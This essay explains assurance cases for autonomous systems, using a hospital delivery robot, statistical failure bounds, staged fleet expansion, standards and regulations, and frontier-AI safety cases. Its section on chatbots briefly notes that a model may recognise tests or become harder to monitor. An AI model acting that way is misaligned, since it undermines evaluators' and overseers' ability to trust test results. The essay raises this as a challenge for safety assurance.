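These five cases were chosen because something went wrong, so even perfect accounts of them could not show how often test records mislead. They might be five out of 50 records that people relied on, or five out of 50,000. There is one example of each main cause, but the causes may not be equally common. The selection also leaves out cases where a poor test record kept a safe machine out of use, because nobody holds an inquiry into those. To estimate how often records mislead, researchers would have to list claims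 based on test records before anyone knew the outcomes, then follow up every one.

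## Building an assurance case from the record and keeping it current

The people who misread the records of Challenger, Ariane 5 and the Therac-25 relied on assumptions that hardly anyone had checked. An assurance case requires an operator to write down such assumptions and the evidence for each. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and the car industry and healthcare have since adopted them. The delivery robot is simple enough to illustrate a complete assurance case.

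### The robot's case

The operator claims that over the next twelve months, on its current wards and routes, the robot will have fewer than one hazardous failure per 1,000 missions. At 3,000 missions a year, that allows two or three hazardous failures. The hospital can't determine from statistics whether that is acceptable. The claim depends on five sub-claims and is unsupported if any of them fails. The evidence in the table is invented.

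| Sub-claim | Evidence | Defeater | What would withdraw it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The record is complete | The log matches the robot's own mission counter, and it caught all 60 hazardous events that staff staged | Staff staged the events where the cameras see best | A hazardous failure that comes to light some other way |
| The record represents the intended use | Wards, hours and crowding in the log match next year's schedule | A ward closes and its beds fill the corridors | More than 35% of a month's missions in crowded corridors |
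| The tested version is the fielded one | The robot reports a code computed from its software, map and settings before each mission | The supplier changes a setting on its own server, which the code doesn't cover | Any mismatch or unannounced change |
| The failure bound holds | 3,000 missions with no recorded hazardous failure, and grounds for 90% prior confidence in the goal | Missions on the same morning share a cause, so they are not separate trials | One hazardous failure, until the record reaches about 7,660 missions |
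| Monitoring would reveal a departure | Staff noticed every unannounced drill within a day | The person who receives the alarms goes on leave | A missed drill, or a week's backlog of video |

Staff can use the mission counter to find missions missing from the log, but they have to stage failures to find out whether the log misses any. They might put a dummy in the robot's path, or park the robot across a fire door when nobody is around. If they stage 60 such events and the log records them all, then by the zero-failure bound it misses no more than about 5% of them in general.

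Because of that 5%, the 3,000 missions count as only about 2,850, which supports a limit of one hazardous failure per 950 missions. By the classical method, the operator needs about 150 more missions to support the claim. With conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) and 90% prior confidence, the existing record still gives about 99% confidence in it.

More complete records make the first sub-claim easier to defend. Salako and Muhammad cite an American field trial of connected cars, in which researchers recorded vehicle data ten times a second, along with synchronised video. Analysts later reviewed the recordings, noted the lighting, weather and road layout, and classified alerts as valid, false or missed.

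For the third sub-claim, the operator has to decide which changes matter. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) recommends code isolation, or keeping safety-critical software apart from everything else. The supplier could then keep the old record after changing the robot's status display and running a short test. Isolation adds cost at the start and needs a modular design. It wouldn't help with a retrained obstacle detector, because the detector is itself safety-critical.

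The 90% prior confidence is the hardest part of the case to support with evidence. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, argue that there is no scientific basis for claiming that a particular set of development precautions achieves a particular failure rate. They add that experts judge probabilities well only where they regularly find out whether they were right, as weather forecasters and bookmakers do. Few software experts have that experience with very reliable systems. The operator should therefore record who chose the 90% and why, so that a reviewer can challenge it.

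### How doubts about the parts add up

An assurance case can be fairly doubtful even if each of its sub-claims is probably true. Suppose a reviewer is 99% confident in the failure bound and 95% confident in each of the other four sub-claims. The chance that at least one is false could be as high as 21% (1% + 4 × 5%), so confidence in the whole case could be as low as 79%.

Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, show what such doubt does to the expected failure rate. If an assessor has confidence p that the rate is at most L, and is sure that it is at most H even if that claim is wrong, the expected rate is at most

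pL + (1 − p)H

In one example, an assessor is 99% confident in a rate of one accident per billion uses and accepts that the rate could be as high as one per 1,000 if the claim is wrong. The expected rate is then up to about one per 100,000, which is 10,000 times the claimed rate and comes almost entirely from the 1% chance that the claim is wrong.

For the robot, suppose the rate could be one hazardous failure per 100 missions if the case is wrong. The clean log can't rule this out as it normally would, because the doubt is partly about the log itself. With 79% confidence in the case, the expected rate is up to 0.79 × 0.001 + 0.21 × 0.01, or about one failure per 350 missions. Much longer testing could remove the remaining 1% doubt about the failure bound, but would improve the expected rate only to about one per 360. Raising confidence in the other four sub-claims to 99% each would improve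 it to about one per 690. Once the log is reasonably long, the operator gains more from checking the cameras and the version numbers than from running more missions.

Accident-free operation reduces the doubt, but slowly. Bishop and colleagues consider an assessor who is 80% confident in a rate of one accident per 100,000 uses. The worst-case expected rate falls to one per 10,000 only after about 1,000 accident-free uses. A stricter initial claim, held with the same confidence, would hardly reduce the risk in early use.

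### Indicators, defeaters and dynamic cases

The operator also has to notice when a sub-claim stops being true. UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous products, uses safety performance indicators for this. Each is a measured quantity with a threshold that shows whether a claim in the case still holds. The share of missions in crowded corridors is a safety performance indicator because the robot's second sub-claim depends on it. No claim in the case depends on the share of late deliveries, so that is an ordinary performance figure.

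Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, explain that under UL 4600 the safety case should be updated with feedback from operation. They also distinguish lagging indicators, which count actual harm, from leading indicators, which may give earlier warning. Collisions are a lagging indicator, while crowding is a leading one that is useful only if crowds make the robot more dangerous.

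Denney, Pai and Habli proposed dynamic safety cases in 2015 to organise this work throughout a system's life. Engineers identify the weak points in the argument, monitor them, analyse what the data imply for the case, and respond by changing the system or the case. For the robot, the response matters most, because a hospital can easily display twenty indicators without giving anybody the authority to stop the robot.

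Some doubts have no indicator, and a reviewer may raise them as objections, such as the one about where staff staged the hazardous events. Assurance 2.0, an approach to writing assurance cases, gives these objections, called defeaters, an explicit place in the argument. Salako and Muhammad say it calls for continuous assurance, more rigour and a probabilistic treatment of evidence.

The operator could refute the objection by having someone else choose 60 new places, including some in the cameras' blind spots. If the log misses events at any of those places, the operator has to install more cameras or lower the share of failures it assumes the log catches. If a doubt is too small to justify either change, the operator can state it in the case as a residual risk. The operator should also keep a record of the objections it has refuted, because changing the cameras could make this one valid again.

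### An indicator crosses its threshold

The 35% threshold for crowded corridors comes from the failure bound. In the record, 14% of missions were in crowded corridors, and in the worst case the failure rate rises in proportion to that share.

With 90% prior confidence, and allowing for the 5% of failures that the log may miss, the record supports the claim at 95% confidence until crowded missions make up about 39% of the total. The operator sets a lower threshold of 35%, or 87 of a month's 250 missions.

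In January a burst pipe closes a ward, and staff line the nearest corridor with beds. By the end of the month, 110 missions (44%) have gone through crowded corridors, but none has ended in a hazardous failure.

1. On the day the count crosses the threshold, the duty manager bars the robot from that corridor during visiting hours. She doesn't wait for an investigation, because the case gives her the authority to act on the indicator alone.
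2. An engineer checks that the rise is real. A new camera, or a new definition of "crowded", could have produced the same figure.
3. The operator withdraws the second sub-claim, and with it the top claim, for the current mix of missions. Recalculated at 44%, confidence in the claim is about 94% instead of 99%.
4. In February the crowded share is 22%. The operator restores the claim with a new condition, that the robot stays out of the corridor during visiting hours until the ward reopens.
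5. The operator adds planned ward closures to the list of leading indicators. It also starts counting crowded missions weekly, since a monthly count could have come four weeks late.

The drop from 99% to 94% is small mainly because the assessor started at 90%. For an assessor who started at 50%, confidence would fall from 93% to 65%. Since 93% is already below 95%, that assessor wouldn't have accepted the case in the first place.

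### Expanding in stages

The hospital board is still considering forty more robots. With a uniform prior, the chance that none of them would have a hazardous failure in their first year was about 2.4%. The board could buy a few at a time and stop if something goes wrong, but it would have to decide how quickly to expand.

Bishop and colleagues' 2022 paper gives a rule for this. The rule's simplest form requires some prior confidence that the system's design can never cause the accident in question. That is implausible for the whole list of hazards, since the robot may well block a fire door one day, but more plausible for serious injuries alone. Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that the robot's bumper and low speed limit rule out any serious injury caused by its software.

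Let P be that confidence, n the number of missions so far without a serious injury, and m the number planned for the next stage. If the assessor is wrong, each mission has some unknown probability q of seriously injuring someone. The chance that the next stage passes without a serious injury is

[P + (1 − P)(1 − q)^(n + m)] / [P + (1 − P)(1 − q)^n]

Since q is unknown, the method uses whichever value makes this chance smallest. As with the expected failure rate, the worst case is a robot somewhere between the safest and the most dangerous. Strigini and Povyakalo prove that no other prior with the same P gives a lower result.

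With P at 90%, n at 3,000 and m at 9,000, the worst case is a robot that seriously injures someone about once in 6,300 missions. In that case, there is a 95% chance that the next stage will cause no serious injuries.

The minimum prior confidence depends only on P and on the ratio of m to n. If the next stage is as long as the record so far, the minimum is 2√P/(1 + √P), which is 97% when P is 90% and 83% when P is 50%. Bishop and colleagues calculate the minimum for other ratios.

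| Length of next stage, relative to all use so far | Prior needed for a 95% chance of no accident | Prior needed for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 times | 50% | 86% |
| Equal | 82% | 96% |
| 3 times | 90% | 98% |
| 10 times | 93% | 99% |
| 100 times | 95% | 99% |

The last row shows that the record contributes little to a forecast that goes far beyond it. The record helps most when the next stage is short. Even an assessor who begins at 50% can approve a stage a fifth as long as the record.

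At 90%, each stage can be three times as long as all use so far, so the hospital could expand like this, with 3,000 missions per robot each year:

| Year | Robots | Missions before this year | Most missions the rule allows | Missions planned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | – | 3,000 |
| 2 | 3 | 3,000 | 9,000 | 9,000 |
| 3 | 12 | 12,000 | 36,000 | 36,000 |
| 4 | 41 | 48,000 | 144,000 | 123,000 |

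If the hospital instead ran all 41 robots in the second year, the risk of a serious injury that year could be as high as 9%. The staged plan keeps the risk below 5% in each year, as judged at the start of that year. But judged from the end of the first year, the risk over the whole staged plan is also up to about 9%, because staging doesn't make the robots safer. If the design has a dangerous fault, the hospital is more likely to discover it while running three or twelve robots than while running 41. It will have spent less money by then, and fewer robots will be running while staff work out what happened.

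A growing fleet also uses up its allowance sooner than a fleet of constant size. If a supplier adds robots at a constant rate, total use grows with the square of time. If k is the ratio of permitted future use to past use, the safe period ahead is √(k + 1) − 1 times the period since deliveries began. With k at 3, a year of clean deliveries supports one more year for the growing fleet, compared with three for a fleet of constant size.

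A sudden expansion shortens the period further. In one of Bishop and colleagues' examples, five vehicles run on a restricted site for 24 months without an accident, with k at 5. If the fleet stayed at five, that record would cover the next ten years. Once the operator starts adding ten vehicles a month, the record covers only about ten months. If the operator adds three vehicles a month for the first year and ten a month after that, the period never falls below 15.4 months.

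*Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) makes a similar argument about aircraft. It notes that the Airbus A320 series had made over 62 million flights, while tests before certification might provide about 1,000 flights. Such tests can't support a claim about an aircraft type's whole lifetime, but combined with evidence from development they may support one about a small fleet's first six months. The operating record from those months then helps support a claim about the next six.

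Like the earlier calculations, the rule applies only if the recorded missions are a fair sample of future ones and the system stays the same or changes only in ways shown not to make it less safe. One robot's missions on three wards are a poor sample of what 41 robots will meet across the whole site. Bishop and colleagues think the method could cover the whole life of a vehicle in a mine or factory, but only the early use of a car sold to the public.

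A single accident also reduces the guaranteed confidence to zero, because it disproves the belief that the accident was impossible. That response is sensible when a small fleet causes a serious injury, but it would be too harsh for a large fleet with an acceptable but non-zero accident rate, which will eventually have an accident. A system that meets a target of one accident per 10,000 uses has a 10% chance of at least one in its first 1,000 uses and a 50% chance by about 7,000. Bishop and colleagues had not yet extended the method to large fleets of this kind.

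### What institutions ask for

The Department of Defense's September 2025 guidebook recommends building the assurance case while engineers are still developing the system, so that weaknesses in the argument can lead to design changes. It advises them to break the top claim into sub-claims until each is specific enough for evidence to support it, and to document possible defeaters and the answers to them. The department offers this as guidance and states that the guidebook is not a directive.

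The guidebook also says that future autonomous systems will probably need testing after acceptance, since many of the most serious failures are very rare and complete testing beforehand is often impossible. It recommends logging, user feedback, regular tests in realistic scenarios, and red teams that try to make the fielded system fail. It suggests tracking progress with growth curves of major failures, minor failures, losses of control and wrong decisions, but warns that most such models ignore changes in the environment. Its advice on assurance cases doesn't specify how much failure-free use should support a claim.

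Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, go further in tying a system's approval to its later record. Most of them worked at the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. In their framework, every system has the same top claim, that within its defined scope it will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risks throughout its life. Developers prepare a plan, build the case and get it accepted, but acceptance depends on their maintaining the case afterwards.

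Operators watch for drift, signs of mishaps and changes in performance, and use version control, including for retrained models. They reassess the system at regular intervals, after major changes, and whenever an unexpected risk may have appeared. One aim is to catch problems that specialists miss because each checks only their own area. For example, a safety board may approve a robot's mechanical parts without considering that someone could fool its vision system with a specially printed patch.

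Kapusta and colleagues leave the acceptable level of risk, the test methods and the division of responsibilities to each programme. That makes the framework easy to adapt to different systems, but two programmes could follow it faithfully and require very different amounts of evidence. For the robot, following the framework would ensure that somebody wrote down a crowding threshold, but wouldn't show whether it should be 35% or 70%.

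European law makes some of this compulsory. Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to collect and analyse data on how their systems perform throughout their lifetime, and to use it to check that the systems still comply with the Act. Under amendments that entered into force in July 2026, these duties begin on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the kind of system. The record serves mainly to reveal problems after a system reaches the market, and Article 72 sets no failure rate that providers must use it to demonstrate.

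### Safety cases for frontier AI

Researchers have proposed similar arguments for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. *Safety Cases for Frontier AI* suggests that companies could use safety cases to regulate themselves and that governments could require such cases.

AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, wrote early safety case sketches to map uncertainties and open problems, and warned that nobody should expect sketches in 2024 to give high confidence. It expected most of the crucial details to depend on scientific debate about experiments. Past operation can't provide much evidence for such a sketch, because the systems it covers don't exist yet.

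Cârlan and colleagues proposed dynamic safety cases for frontier AI the same year, borrowing safety performance indicators from self-driving cars. Their system would partly automate finding the claims that new data cast doubt on. They illustrated it with a case about a model's ability to help with cyberattacks. In such a case, new test results or a reported misuse could show that an earlier claim about the model's limits no longer holds. The developer can use the record mainly to decide when to revisit the argument, and the original argument still has to be sound.

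A chatbot developer would have trouble with every row of the robot's table. Graders miss some failures. Requests and standing instructions change within a single release, and the model may recognise tests or become harder to monitor.

Replaying past conversations gives at least a rough forecast for common failures. It is harder to forecast from a staged release, where a company offers a new model to a small group first, because volunteers who like trying new software are probably not a fair sample of later users. Even 100,000 conversations without a failure would only support an upper bound of about one failure per 33,000 conversations, which could still mean hundreds of failures a day in a service with tens of millions of daily conversations.

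### Whether assurance cases help

Critics object that assurance cases encourage confirmation bias. Leveson, who documented the Therac-25 accidents, has argued that people whose task is to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it isn't. She has also complained of how little evidence there is that assurance cases make systems safer. This bias could easily have affected the robot's case, because the operator staged the 60 hazardous events, chose where to stage them and then reported that the log had recorded them all.

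Defenders of assurance cases can reply that recording defeaters counteracts this bias by making the author look for reasons the case might be wrong. That works only if someone without a stake in the answer does some of the looking, because a supplier that writes its own list can fill it with objections it already knows how to answer. A hospital could ask a rival supplier's engineer, or the porter who most dislikes the robot, to spend a day finding objections.

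Another reply is that the alternatives have the same weakness. According to Bishop and colleagues, Western aviation regulators accept compliance with guidelines on good development practice and don't ask for a statistical argument about design faults in software. Strigini and Povyakalo argue that nobody can say what failure rate those practices achieve. If they are right, a certificate of compliance leaves the same gap and shows less of the reasoning. This is a fair point about transparency, but it doesn't show that writing the reasoning down prevents accidents.

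The Department of Defense warns that assurance cases take considerable time and resources, that cases for complex systems become hard to manage, and that overall confidence in a case is hard to assess. A long case could also mislead reviewers who assume its length means it is thorough.

Better evidence would help settle the argument. Bishop and colleagues suggest that companies and regulators study how often safety claims have turned out to be wrong, and by how much. Researchers could also test the format itself by giving two groups of reviewers the same evidence about a robot, with the same planted flaws, but giving only one group a structured case. They could then count how many flaws each group finds.
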